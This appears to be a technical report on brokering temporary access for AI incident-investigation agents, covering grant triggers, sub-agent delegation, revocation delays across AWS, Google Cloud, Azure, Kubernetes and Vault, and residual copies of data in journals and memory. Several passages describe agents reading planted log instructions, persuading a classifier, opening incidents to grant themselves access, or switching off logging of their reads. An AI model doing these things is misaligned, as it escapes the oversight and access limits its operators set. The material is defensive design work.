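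The broker repeats the searches so that the approver can see the evidence without the agent's interpretation. Anthropic similarly withholds Claude's own messages from its classifier, because the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision. A persuasive explanation could also have come from text planted by an outsider. For this purpose, metrics are better evidence than log lines, because an outsider can push a number up but can't write instructions in it.

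A list of running queries without customers' details reveals little, so Maria can approve this request alone. If the agent asked to read individual payments, the owner of the payment data should also have to agree. If nobody answers, the broker should refuse the request, and the agent can report that it couldn't check the database.

Once Maria approves, the broker could issue the agent a separate five-minute credential for the database or, as the MCP procedure suggests, replace the agent's token with a broader one. The separate credential is probably better because the extra access then ends before the rest of the grant.

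### Who can set off a grant?

If an alert opens an incident and the incident unlocks access, anyone who can trigger the alert can also trigger the grant. If outsiders did this, as in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, they wouldn't receive the credential, but the agent might read text they had planted.

The shop can make this harder by requiring a second sign of trouble that outsiders can't easily produce, such as the failure of a test order that the shop places every minute. A flood of faulty requests would raise the error rate, but the test orders would still succeed unless the flood overwhelmed the service. In the real incident, about a third of orders were failing, so a test order would very likely have failed within a few minutes. But some faults affect only certain customers and would never show up in a test order. For an alert without the second sign, the broker could therefore grant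 access only to metrics and require an engineer's approval for the logs.

An hourly limit on automatic grants would also help, although an attacker could use it up just before a real outage. Requests over the limit should therefore go to an engineer instead of failing.

The other weakness is that an agent able to open incidents may authorise its own access. Suppose the shop's agent suspects that the payroll system is involved and opens an incident for it. The rule maps payroll to the payroll logs, the broker finds an open incident, and the agent gets access that nobody intended. An agent could do this without malice, having found that opening an incident is the quickest way past an error.

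The broker should accept only incidents opened by the monitoring system or a person, though the agent can suggest one. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit an incident, because it could change its own scope by changing the affected service, or keep renewing its credential by reopening the incident. Permission to edit alerts or the topology could have the same effect. Azure SRE Agent can change monitoring settings even at its Reader level, so a company that tied grants to Azure alerts would need to check that the agent couldn't create an alert.

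An agent could trigger a grant by accident. If one of its queries slows a database enough to set off an alert, the broker might give the agent access to that database's logs too. To prevent this, the broker can require an engineer's approval when an alert concerns a system the agent is already querying.

### Giving a sub-agent less access

An agent can divide an investigation among sub-agents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions. One might search the payment logs while another compares configurations. If both use the parent agent's credential, an attacker who plants text in the payment logs could make the first sub-agent read anything the parent can.

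The parent should instead ask the broker for a narrower credential for each sub-agent. With token exchange, the broker takes the parent's token and returns one that covers only the payment logs and expires no later than the parent's. The new token still identifies Maria as the person. Its "act" field lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the parent as an earlier one.

The standard by Jones and colleagues requires the log store to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. Recording the parent therefore doesn't limit the sub-agent, so the new token itself must carry the narrower scope. The standard allows a narrower token but doesn't require one, so the broker needs its own rule requiring a narrower scope. The standard also doesn't link the two tokens, so cancelling the parent's token may leave the sub-agent's token working until it expires.

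Records of who delegated to whom can also become unreliable as tokens pass through several systems. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that RFC 8693 has no common rules for preserving and checking the delegation chain over successive exchanges, and proposes some. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to narrow access through token exchange without adding new token fields. Both are still individual drafts.

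The holder of another kind of token, a macaroon, can add restrictions without going back to the issuer. The parent could add "payment logs only" and "until 14:15" before handing the token over, and the sub-agent couldn't remove them. Surapani and colleagues note that this works only if the system that checks the token can interpret the restrictions.

Anthropic found that, inside a sub-agent, the parent agent's instructions look like requests from the user, so every task seems fully authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the parent agent delegates it, and can refuse it. It checks the sub-agent's actions again when the results come back, but then it only adds a warning.

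A sub-agent could mislead a broker by citing its parent's instruction as the reason it needs wider access. Only the parent should therefore request wider access, and the approver should judge whether the incident calls for it. The sub-agent also shouldn't receive any access that its parent lacks, because it can pass whatever it reads back to the parent in its results.

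## How is access revoked, and how quickly does it stop?

By 14:31 the shop has restored its fifty database connections, orders are going through again, and Maria closes INC-4127. The broker won't renew the agent's credential, but the one it issued at 14:20 doesn't expire until 14:35. Unless somebody intervenes, the agent can keep reading the payment logs for four minutes after the incident ends.

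Those four minutes hardly matter if the agent is finishing its report, but they matter more if Maria wants to stop it because it has started following instructions planted in a log. How quickly she can stop it depends on how each system checks the agent's credential.

### Ending a credential or ending its permissions

Access can end in four ways, and people tend to call all of them "revoking". The simplest is expiry, where the credential has a fixed end time and every system should refuse it afterwards without anyone having to act.

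A broker can also refuse to renew a credential. This stops the agent from getting another one but does not end access before the current one expires.

An administrator can remove the permissions from the role behind the credential. If the system looks up those permissions at each request, the agent's requests start to fail even though its credential is still genuine. If the token lists the permissions, the agent keeps its access until the token expires. Auth0, which runs login systems for other companies, warns customers that when they delete a role, its permissions stay active in any access tokens it has already issued.

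The issuer can invalidate the credential itself by recording that it is no longer valid. This works only if the systems that accept the credential check that record or receive the update some other way.

AWS doesn't cancel temporary credentials once it has issued them, but it checks their permissions every time someone uses them, so a policy that denies everything makes them useless. AWS's documentation uses "revoke" for both cancelling credentials and denying their permissions, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that they "cannot be revoked" once issued, while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says "You can revoke these credentials".

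### Why a token can outlive its revocation

The token that the broker issued when Maria joined the incident is self-contained, so the log store can check the broker's signature, read the scope and expiry time, and answer the request without contacting the broker. This is fast, and it works even when the broker is down. But the log store can't tell from the token whether Maria has closed the incident. A signature proves that a trusted issuer made a statement, but it doesn't show whether the issuer has since withdrawn it (API Evangelist, 2026).

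Entra ID, Microsoft's login system, issues tokens of this kind. After an administrator disables a user's account and revokes its refresh tokens, an attacker who already holds an access token may be able to use it for another 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), which accompanies a study by the security company ERNW.

The OAuth token revocation standard (RFC 7009) lets software ask the issuer to cancel a token. The request goes only to the issuer, so a log store that never contacts the issuer will keep accepting the token. As API Evangelist points out, the standard also allows for a delay during which some servers have received the cancellation and others haven't. A successful reply to the revocation request therefore doesn't prove that access has stopped.

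Token introspection (RFC 7662) lets the log store check with the issuer whether a token is still active. If it checks before every read, a cancelled token stops working at once, but each read needs an extra request and depends on the issuer being available. Reusing each result for 30 seconds would reduce the load, but a cancelled token could then keep working for up to 30 seconds. Entra ID does not support introspection. According to Insinuator, Microsoft considers checking with the issuer on every call too expensive.

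The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, avoids these repeated checks. The issuer sends a message to the systems that accept its tokens when something important changes, such as an administrator disabling an account. Those systems can then reject tokens before they expire.

Microsoft has built its own service on this standard, and ERNW tested how many Microsoft resources support it. ERNW obtained tokens for 780 resources and could inspect 740 of them. Only 33 of the 740, about 4.5 per cent, supported the service. Azure Resource Manager, through which administrators manage most Azure resources, showed no sign of support, and neither did Azure's storage service or its password store.

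The researchers also measured how quickly four supported services stopped accepting a token. SharePoint Online and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds, but Exchange Online often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had explicitly revoked access. They measured each combination of service and event only three times, so these figures are rough.

Microsoft's service can also make the problem worse, because tokens that support it can last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Only seven of the 33 resources issued such long-lived tokens in the tests. Microsoft allows the longer lifetime because it expects to end tokens early if necessary, but removing a role isn't on its published list of events that end a token early, and the researchers didn't test whether removing one has that effect.

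Continuous access evaluation does little to help investigation agents. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, for software identities it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, an interface to Microsoft's business services, and it excludes managed identities. Azure SRE Agent normally works under a managed identity.

The shop has a simpler solution because its agent reads logs through a query proxy. The proxy can check that INC-4127 is still open before it runs each query, and refuse the next query after Maria closes the incident. Whether the agent's token is still valid then matters little, as long as no other system accepts it.

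### AWS: denying sessions issued before a given time

An agent that reads AWS directly needs a different revocation method. AWS role credentials last one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer allows it. Some other types of temporary credential can last 36 hours, and the minimum is 15 minutes.

An administrator can end credentials early by opening the role in AWS's console and choosing "Revoke active sessions". AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that this attaches a policy to the role that denies every action by credentials issued before a set time. That time is about 30 seconds after the revocation, so the policy also blocks credentials issued while it is still spreading through AWS's systems.

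The denial doesn't apply to credentials issued after that time, so an agent that can still assume the role can get a new credential and carry on. A customer who used this button on AWS DevOps Agent's reading role might interrupt the agent for only about half a minute, because the role still trusts the DevOps Agent service. The customer has to remove that trust first and then use the button, because removing the trust leaves existing credentials working.

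The button also affects everyone who is using the role. If the shop's broker uses one role for three investigations, closing one of them this way would cut off all three. The broker can avoid this by setting a source identity, a label that AWS attaches to the session, when it obtains the credential. An administrator can then add a policy to the role that denies only sessions with that label:

```json
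{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceIdentity": "INC-4127" }
    }
  }
}
```

The session name that the broker uses for the audit log could serve the same purpose, but it can change when an agent uses one role to assume another. The source identity is fixed and passes to the new session, so a sub-agent that gets its access this way keeps the label INC-4127. The denial then covers its requests too, although an administrator has to add the policy to each role involved. This policy has no time condition, so if the shop reopens the incident, the broker needs a new label.

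Explicitly denying access is safer than deleting the permissions from the role. Some AWS resources, such as storage buckets, have their own policies that can grant a role access. AWS warns that this access can still work after an administrator edits only the role, unless the role's policy explicitly denies it. AWS also advises adding a denial to the resource's policy.

None of these changes takes effect everywhere at once. AWS says that policy updates might take a few minutes, and its security blog describes the delay as "several seconds or longer". Occasionally it is much longer. One evening in December 2023, changes to roles and policies stopped reaching some regions for nearly two hours, according to AWS status messages reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). Existing permissions kept working throughout. A denial issued then might not have reached those regions, but credentials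 would still have expired on time.

A session policy can end access before the credential expires. AWS's temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, but Maria might approve only five for an extra database. The broker can add a condition to the session policy that allows the reads only until, say, 14:13. AWS checks the time of each request against that limit, so access ends after five minutes. Because the broker sets the limit when it obtains the credential, no later change has to spread through AWS.

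### Google Cloud: minutes for a role, longer for a group

In Google Cloud, an administrator normally ends an agent's access by removing its role or adding a policy that denies it permission. The change typically takes effect in two minutes but can take seven minutes or longer, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. Until then, the agent may still have access.

Companies often give roles to a group and then add people or software to it. Removing an agent from a group typically takes effect after several minutes but can take hours. Google Cloud also says that removals generally spread more slowly than additions. A broker should therefore grant the role directly to the agent's identity.

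Terra, a research platform that runs on Google Cloud, also reported delays in its support notice *Delays in Google IAM permissions propagating*. The delays ranged from a couple of minutes to, rarely, a few hours, but they affected new permissions, so they don't show how long revocation takes.

In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon tested a different kind of credential, the API keys that software uses to call some Google services. In ten trials over two days, he created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests per second until Google stopped accepting them. The last successful request came between 8 and 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16 minutes. Google tells users who delete a key that it can no longer make requests. When Leon reported the delay, Google declined to fix it.

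Access also declined unevenly after a key was deleted. One minute later, 79 per cent of requests still succeeded in one trial but only 5 per cent in another, probably because the deletion reached different servers at different times. Someone who tried a deleted key once and got an error could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it no longer worked.

An agent that works through a Google Cloud role wouldn't normally read data with such a key, but the result matters for companies that have connected an agent to a Google service with one. The delay depends heavily on the type of credential. In Leon's tests, a newer kind of key for Google's Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and a service account key, which software uses to prove its identity, stopped after about five seconds. He also cites earlier work by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted AWS access keys kept working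 for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials with them.

### Azure: a token that can stay in a cache for a day

Azure caches managed identity tokens for around 24 hours. Microsoft's *Managed identity best practice recommendations* warns that this can delay permission changes by several hours if the identity gets its permissions through a group or an application role, because the token lists those memberships. Customers can't force Azure to refresh the token early.

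Microsoft's solution is to give permissions directly to the identity rather than through a group. In Microsoft's older post *Understanding Azure MSI (Managed Service Identity) tokens & caching*, an engineer explains that Azure checks direct permissions at each request, even while the token stays in the cache. Azure SRE Agent's identity receives roles on the resource groups the customer chooses, so the cache may not delay revocation for it. But if a customer also put the agent's identity in a group and removed it at 14:31, the agent could still have the group's read access that evening.

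Azure services also differ in how quickly they respond to a direct change. *Managed Identity RBAC Propagation vs Token Cache* describes a test in April 2026 that removed three roles from one managed identity simultaneously and then tried each service about every 17 seconds. Azure's storage service refused access at the first attempt, 10 seconds after the removal. Key Vault, Azure's password store, refused it after about 45 seconds. Service Bus, which passes messages between programs, kept accepting requests for about 312 seconds.

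The tester also restarted the application to make it fetch a new token, but Service Bus still accepted its requests. The service was evidently relying on a stored permission decision, so replacing or deleting the agent's token wouldn't have helped. The delay was within the 10 minutes that Microsoft tells customers to expect, but this was a single test in one region, and other customers may see different times.

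With on-behalf-of access, Azure SRE Agent uses a token that belongs to a person. If an administrator's account is compromised while the agent is using their token, disabling the account may not stop the agent immediately. Azure Resource Manager didn't support early revocation in ERNW's tests, so the token might keep working there until it expires. Removing the administrator's roles would probably end the access sooner.

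### Kubernetes and HashiCorp Vault

Kubernetes normally checks an identity's roles on every request, so deleting the role binding that lets the agent read the payment namespace should stop new reads within seconds. A Kubernetes token lasts at least 10 minutes, and the cluster's administrator can set a maximum. The broker can also tie a token to a record in the cluster, so that deleting the record makes Kubernetes reject the token.

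On Amazon's EKS, revoking the AWS role's sessions probably won't keep the agent out of the cluster. The cluster identifies the agent by checking with AWS which identity signed its request, and that check works even for a role whose policy denies everything. Someone therefore has to remove the agent's permissions in the cluster itself, including any access entry that DevOps Agent has left behind.

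HashiCorp Vault stores secrets and issues temporary credentials, so a company can use it as part of an access broker. Vault gives each temporary credential a lease, which an administrator can revoke early. Whether revoking the lease ends access depends on the type of credential. For a database, Vault can create a user for one investigation and delete that user when the lease ends. For temporary AWS credentials, Vault has nothing to delete, so they keep working until they expire. To stop them sooner, the administrator also has to add a denial in AWS.

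Vault leases can last up to 32 days by default, so anyone using Vault for investigations should set a much shorter maximum. The table compares the five systems.

| System | Usual life of a credential | Main way to end access early | Delay | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 15 minutes to 12 hours for a role | Deny earlier sessions or one labelled session | Seconds to a few minutes | New sessions, if the agent can still assume the role; long-term keys |
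| Google Cloud | One hour by default, up to 12 if an administrator allows it | Remove the role or deny the permission | Typically 2 minutes, sometimes 7 or more; possibly hours for groups | Separate API keys |
| Azure | 60 to 90 minutes for a person's token; about 24 hours in the managed-identity cache | Remove roles assigned directly to the identity | Up to 10 minutes; several hours for groups | Group permissions listed in a cached token |
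| Kubernetes | At least 10 minutes, with a maximum set by the administrator | Delete the role binding or the record tied to the token | Normally seconds | Connections that are already open |
| HashiCorp Vault | Set by the administrator, up to 32 days by default | Revoke the lease | Depends on the system that accepts the credential | Temporary AWS credentials |

### How long does the agent keep its access?

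Suppose the broker had issued a single 60-minute credential at 14:02. It would have expired at 15:02, 31 minutes after Maria closed the incident. If she revokes it, access ends when the revocation takes effect or when the credential expires, whichever comes first:

*remaining access = the smaller of (time until expiry) and (delay in acting + delay in propagation)*

The delay in acting is the time between closing the incident and starting the revocation. The delay in propagation is the time the revocation then takes to reach the systems that check the credential. The table gives some worked examples.

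| Credential | Revocation | Access ends | Time after 14:31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes, issued at 14:02 | None | 15:02 | 31 minutes |
| 60 minutes, issued at 14:02 | Starts at 14:35, takes 2 minutes | 14:37 | 6 minutes |
| 60 minutes, issued at 14:02 | Starts at 14:35, takes 7 minutes | 14:42 | 11 minutes |
| 60 minutes, issued at 14:02 | Starts at 15:00, takes 7 minutes | 15:02 | 31 minutes |
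| 15 minutes, issued at 14:20 | None | 14:35 | 4 minutes |

The shop was a little lucky with its 15-minute credential. If Maria had closed the incident at 14:21, just after the renewal, the credential would have stayed valid for another 14 minutes. The maximum is 15 minutes, and the average is seven and a half if incidents close at random points between renewals.

When credentials expire this quickly, revoking them by hand often gains nothing. If Maria took four minutes to start the revocation, the shop's credential would have expired before the revocation took effect. An automatic revocation that began at 14:31 and took two minutes would save two of the four minutes. Short lifetimes also limit access when nobody remembers to revoke a credential or the cloud provider is slow to apply the revocation.

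A credential without an expiry time works until someone revokes it and the revocation takes effect. If Maria deleted a Google API key of the kind Leon tested four minutes after the incident closed, and the key took another 16 minutes to stop working, the median in his tests, the agent could use it for about 20 minutes after the incident closed. If she forgot to delete it, it would work indefinitely.

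How soon someone revokes access depends partly on who has permission to do it. On AWS, that person must be allowed to add policies to the role. The same permission would let them widen the agent's access, so a company may not want every on-call engineer to have it. The broker can hold the permission instead and give engineers a button that only ends a grant. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes a similar arrangement for companies that give an outside supplier temporary access. The access expires by itself, but either an administrator or the person who requested it can end it early.

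### What can keep running

The formula applies to one credential, but an investigation may have created several others, and connections and queries that no longer depend on the original.

The agent may have opened a log stream, a connection that delivers new log lines as the software writes them, to see whether the errors returned after the repair. Kubernetes checks the agent's permission when the stream opens, but may not check again while it stays open. If it doesn't, deleting the role binding at 14:31 would prevent the agent from opening another stream but leave this one open. The same can happen with a database connection, because many databases check the password only when the connection opens.

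A query can also outlast the permission that started it. If the agent starts searching a month of logs at 14:30, the search may continue after the agent can no longer collect the result. The agent learns nothing from it, but the search still uses computing power and may save its result somewhere. Developers can design software to stop such work. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* describes a setting that makes a long-running job fail if an administrator disables the identity behind it.

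Signed download links are web addresses that include proof of permission, so anyone with the link can open the file without logging in. An AWS link signed with temporary credentials stops working once those credentials expire or lose permission to read the file. Some Azure links can be harder to cancel because they depend on a storage account's permanent key rather than the agent's identity. Removing the agent's roles doesn't affect those links, so an administrator may have to replace the key. The shop can avoid the problem by having the proxy return file contents, never links.

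Cancelling the parent agent's token may not cancel its sub-agents' tokens, so the broker also needs a list of every token it has issued for INC-4127. If each sub-agent's token expires no later than its parent's, as the shop's rule requires, no sub-agent can keep access after revocation for longer than the parent could in the worst case.

Revoking the agent's cloud role also doesn't revoke its keys for outside monitoring tools. Even a tool from the same cloud provider can have a separate session. Microsoft's *Lifetime of login token* explains that Azure Managed Grafana, a service for viewing metrics, keeps a login session for 24 hours. After a change to the user's role has spread through Azure, it can take up to five minutes to affect that session.

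Disabling the agent's account in Entra ID may eventually close its account in an outside tool, if that tool copies its list of accounts from Entra ID. Microsoft says this copying typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. It advises companies to make sure that applications also cancel their own session tokens.

### Closing the investigation

The order of the steps matters, because an agent that can still get new credentials can undo the work of revoking the old ones. For the checkout incident, the shop could use this procedure:

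1. Maria closes INC-4127. The broker stops issuing and renewing credentials for it, and the proxy refuses any further queries.
2. The broker stops the agent's tools and those of its sub-agents. The agent can still finish its report from what it has already read.
3. The broker denies every AWS session labelled INC-4127 and deletes the role bindings it created in Kubernetes.
4. The broker cancels running queries and closes log streams and database connections.
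5. The broker revokes any separate keys, logins or links that it created for the incident in other tools.
6. The broker waits for the longest expected delay among these systems, then tests whether the agent's access has ended.

For an ordinary closure, the company could skip the denial in AWS and let the 15-minute credential expire. If Maria suspects that someone has manipulated the agent or stolen its credential, the broker should carry out steps 1 to 5 immediately, without waiting for her to close the incident. She may also need to cut off keys that other software also uses, even if this interrupts that software.

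Closing an incident doesn't stop an agent with standing access from obtaining new credentials, so the administrator has to remove whatever lets it obtain them, such as the trust in its AWS role or its roles in Azure.

### Testing that access has stopped

According to AWS, its console can show a new policy immediately while the systems that enforce it are still using the old one, so seeing the change there doesn't confirm that access has stopped. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before depending on it.

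The broker should instead try to read something with the credential it last issued to the agent. The shop could keep a harmless test entry in each of the three log groups for this purpose. The broker requests each entry before the closure, to confirm that the credential works, and again afterwards, when the request should fail with a permission error. A timeout or an empty result doesn't show that access has ended, because the log store could be down or the test entry could be missing.

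One refused request doesn't show that access has stopped if servers receive the change at different times. In one of Leon's trials, 5 per cent of requests still succeeded a minute after deletion. At that rate, a single test has a 95 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that access has stopped. If each request is equally likely to reach any server, the chance that 60 requests all fail is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. Sending 60 requests takes 15 seconds at four per second.

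Requests may not spread so evenly in practice. Leon found that deleted keys worked less often from a machine in Asia than from machines in the United States or Europe. The broker should therefore test from the region where the agent runs and keep testing until the longest expected delay has passed. A five-minute test of Azure's Service Bus would have stopped before access ended.

The broker should also check that the agent can't regain access. It can request a new credential under INC-4127 as the agent, and the request should fail. On AWS, the broker needs to make this request more than 30 seconds after the administrator revokes the role's sessions, because the revocation also denies access to credentials issued during those 30 seconds.

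With 15-minute credentials, a test after a real incident can be misleading. At 14:36 the shop's credential would fail because it had expired, even if the revocation hadn't worked. The shop should therefore occasionally rehearse the procedure with a 60-minute credential and a made-up incident. If requests start to fail long before the hour is up, the revocation works, and the shop can measure the delay in its own system as the time from the revocation to the last successful request.

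## What remains after access ends, and can the agent's reading be checked?

By 14:36 the shop's agent has lost its access, and every test read fails. But revocation only stops new queries, and the agent had already spent half an hour reading. Copies of what it read may now be in the model's context, the investigation's records, a chat channel and a ticket, none of which the broker controls.

### Following one log line

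Suppose a programmer once set the payment service to log failed requests in full, in a format that the proxy's masks don't recognise. One of the lines the agent retrieved looks like this:

```text
13:59:12 ERROR payment order=58213 customer=ana@example.com
auth="Bearer 7Qm2xAz9" msg="no database connection available"
```

The line contains a customer's email address and the token that the payment service uses with the shop's card processor. Anyone who copies the token could send requests to the processor in the shop's name.

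The line goes into the model's context first. An agent's software normally sends the whole context to the model at every step, so it may send the line to the model's provider dozens of times. AWS stores DevOps Agent's data in the Agent Space's region but may run the model elsewhere in the same geography. For Agent Spaces in Singapore, Mumbai and São Paulo, it may run the model anywhere in the world. Microsoft says that if an Azure SRE Agent customer chooses Anthropic's models, the processing may take place in the United States. Both companies say they don't train models on this data.

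The agent's context can remain after the investigation ends. Since August 2026, engineers have been able to send a message to a completed DevOps Agent investigation, which AWS says resumes it "with its full prior context". A week after the outage, an engineer could ask which customers it affected, and the agent might give Ana's address without reading the payment logs again, so the broker would have no request to check.

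DevOps Agent also keeps a journal of every reasoning step and action, and it can't change recorded entries. That makes the journal useful evidence, but if the agent quoted the log line in its reasoning, the quotation stays there. AWS gives no retention period. According to AWS's *Migrating from public preview to general availability*, journals from before the March 2026 release survived it, although engineers lost access to their chats from the same period. The AWS API has operations for deleting an Agent Space or a memory, but none for deleting a single investigation, chat or journal entry. AWS's *DeleteAgentSpace* doesn't specify when the stored data disappears after a customer deletes an Agent Space.

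AWS does limit how long it keeps data in a separate product, CloudWatch investigations. AWS deletes an investigation's data 7 to 90 days after it closes, depending on the period the customer chooses, according to AWS's *CloudWatch investigations data retention*. If the customer never configured the product's settings, AWS deletes the data after 24 hours.

Azure SRE Agent keeps each conversation until someone deletes it. On one page, Microsoft says the agent "never writes raw query results to persistent storage". Microsoft's *Security Overview* says the agent discards the full results, but the saved messages may include excerpts. Both statements could be true, but a one-line excerpt is enough to preserve Ana's address and the token.

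### Memory, chat and tickets

Agents also keep a memory, which they consult in later investigations. DevOps Agent runs a learning process once a day if there have been investigations in the past two weeks. For each alarm, the process stores the causes of past incidents, with evidence from each investigation. AWS's *DevOps Agent Memories* explains that AWS deletes an alarm's entry after two weeks without an update. If the checkout alarm fires every ten days and each investigation updates the entry, AWS never deletes it.

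When a memory is edited, AWS keeps the earlier versions, and engineers can open them. In one of AWS's sample commands, an engineer asks the agent to delete a memory about an old database connection string. Such strings often include a password.

Microsoft tells customers not to put secrets in Azure SRE Agent's memory, because the whole team shares it and can search it. But the agent writes some of that memory itself, including session insights that summarise symptoms, causes and repairs. According to Microsoft's *Data Privacy and Residency*, these insights last until the customer deletes the agent, so deleting a conversation probably leaves behind any insight the agent drew from it.

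The agent's memory can also undermine a narrow scope. In a later incident, the broker might grant access only to the checkout logs, but the agent could still recall text it had read in the payment logs. It could also recall instructions that an attacker had planted in the logs. The shop can reduce both risks by letting the agent remember causes, such as "connection limit too low", but not quotations from logs.

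AWS DevOps Agent can post its findings to Slack and, since October, to Microsoft Teams. If a finding includes a log line, everyone in the channel can read it, and deleting the investigation won't delete the message. Since June, engineers have also been able to export an investigation as text to paste into tickets and documents. Each of these destinations has its own readers and retention period.

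People who can't open the original logs may still be able to read the investigation record. AWS calls these records journals and controls access to them through a separate permission. *DevOps Agent IAM permissions*, from AWS, describes journals as showing the agent's reasoning, actions and data sources. A developer with that permission could see Ana's address without being allowed to read the payment logs. Chats are more private. In an August test by an engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, other users couldn't see a chat until its owner shared a link.

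| Record | How long it lasts | Who can read it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent journal | No period given | Users with the journal permission | Delete the whole Agent Space; AWS lists no operation for one journal |
| AWS DevOps Agent memory of an alarm | Two weeks after its last update | Users of the Agent Space's web app | Delete the single memory |
| Azure SRE Agent conversation | Until someone deletes it | Users with permission to read conversations | Delete the single conversation |
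| Azure SRE Agent session insights | Until the customer deletes the agent | The team, through the agent's memory search | Delete the agent |
| Gemini Cloud Assist investigation | No period given | Users with permission to open investigations | Delete the single investigation |

### Replacing the token and removing the address

Even if revocation ended the agent's own access, the card processor still accepts the token in the log line, so the shop has to replace it. The shop should issue a new token, install it in the payment service and check that payments work before cancelling the old one. It should then test that the processor rejects the old token, and look through the processor's records for requests the shop didn't make.

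All this should happen before anyone searches for copies of the token. A search could take days and still miss a private message or a downloaded report, but once the processor rejects the token, a thief can't use any copies that remain.

The shop can't replace Ana's email address, so it has to delete the copies it can find. Searches are often recorded too, so engineers can search for order number 58213 to avoid making another copy of the address or the token. Audit logs can also contain secrets. In October, AWS warned that its audit log, CloudTrail, records any request field that isn't part of DevOps Agent's interface exactly as the customer sent it.

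The proxy can store the identifier of each log line it returns. If someone discovers months later that a line contained a secret, the shop can look up which investigations received that line, without keeping another copy of the text.

Removing the data before it is logged avoids most of this work. AWS advises this for personal data, which DevOps Agent doesn't filter out of its summaries. If the payment service had logged only the order number and the error, the agent would have reached the same conclusion, and no later copy would have contained the address or the token.

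### The agent's journal and the cloud's access log

A reviewer can consult two kinds of record to learn what the agent read. The agent's own product keeps a journal describing what the agent did and why. The access log, kept by the cloud that holds the data, shows which identity requested what, when, and whether the cloud refused, but usually not the reason for the request or the data returned.

Comparing the access log with the journal can reveal problems that neither shows alone. Suppose the access log contains a search of the stock logs at 14:12 that doesn't appear in the journal. Someone may have used the agent's credential outside the product, or one of the agent's tools may have sent a query that wasn't recorded in the journal. If a search appears only in the journal, the cloud probably wasn't logging that kind of read.

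AWS says CloudTrail automatically records requests made to DevOps Agent, including who sent them, when, and from which IP address. These entries could show that Maria started an investigation, but not which logs the agent searched. The agent searches logs by calling other AWS services through its role, and whether CloudTrail records those calls depends on the customer's settings.

Azure SRE Agent logs each of its outgoing calls in the customer's Application Insights, a monitoring service. Microsoft says the details include the method, web address, duration and status code. The web address may identify a log store without showing what the agent searched for. The agent's product also produces this record itself, so it is closer to self-reporting than to an independent access log.

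### Why a read may leave no trace

Google Cloud describes Gemini Cloud Assist's autonomous actions as "fully audit-logged", but adds that the logs omit any action whose log type the customer hasn't enabled. The same exception applies to actions in chat. An empty log may therefore mean either that the agent read nothing or that Google Cloud wasn't recording reads.

Clouds often leave this logging off because reads are so frequent. The shop's own software might read its order database thousands of times a second, and somebody has to pay to store the records. The three clouds draw the line in slightly different places:

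| Cloud | Recorded by default | Usually off until the customer enables it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Management events, including many requests to list or describe resources | Data events, such as opening a stored file or reading a database item |
| Google Cloud | Admin Activity, mainly changes to resources and settings | Data Access for most services, including reads of log entries |
| Azure | The activity log, which covers changes to resources but not reads | Resource logs, and records of the queries that people and software run on stored logs |

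These defaults also affect whether a team can trace who read an investigation. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist audit logging*, creating or deleting an investigation in Gemini Cloud Assist produces an Admin Activity entry, but opening one produces a Data Access entry. With the default settings, the shop could find out who deleted the checkout investigation but not who had read Ana's address in it. Updating a saved revision never produces an audit entry.

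The shop can limit read logging to the resources that the agent's grants may cover. Someone should then run a test search as the agent and check that it appears in the log, because two actions in the same service may fall into different categories.

A query proxy can log every query the agent sends, which makes it easier to check what the agent read. But the proxy reads the data with its own credential, so the cloud's log lists the proxy instead of the agent. The proxy should obtain a separate credential for each incident, labeled with the incident number, so that the two logs can be compared.

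The agent also shouldn't be able to turn off the logging. Azure SRE Agent's Monitoring Contributor role lets it change which resource logs Azure collects. In principle, the agent could stop Azure from recording its reads, although the activity log would show that change.

### Comparing the grant with what the agent read

The broker labelled the agent's AWS credentials INC-4127, so a reviewer can collect every logged request with that label. If the broker used the source identity for the label, the results include requests from sub-agents that switched roles. The reviewer can then compare them with the grant:

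| What the grant covered | What the agent read | Next grant for a checkout alert |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics and topology for the whole shop | Order volume, failure rate, database load and checkout's dependencies | No change |
| Traces | Several failed orders | No change |
| Deployment history for the whole shop | The payment service's releases | No change |
| Payment logs from 13:00 | Entries from 13:55 to 14:05 | Start half an hour before the alert |
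| Checkout logs from 13:00 | Nothing | Start half an hour before the alert |
| Stock logs from 13:00 | Nothing | Grant only if metrics or traces show a fault in the stock service |

The comparison is harder with a ready-made agent. AWS obtains DevOps Agent's credentials itself, so a customer may have to match the times in the journal with those in CloudTrail. In Azure, Application Insights gives the calls from one conversation a shared identifier. The comparison is hardest with Gemini Cloud Assist's chat, because its reads appear under the engineer's name alongside anything the engineer read directly.

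A single incident is weak evidence for narrowing a grant. If one checkout incident in 20 needs the stock logs, there is still a 36 per cent chance that 20 incidents in a row won't need them (0.95 to the power of 20). The shop should start by removing access to sensitive data where the broker can quickly restore that access, as it can for the stock logs.

An agent may fail to read data it needs, as happened with the deployment configuration in some of Clark and colleagues' tests. If a company withdrew access to everything its agent ignored, the agent could not correct such oversights in later investigations. Before removing any access, the reviewer should therefore check whether the agent found the right cause and whether the data it read contributed to the answer.

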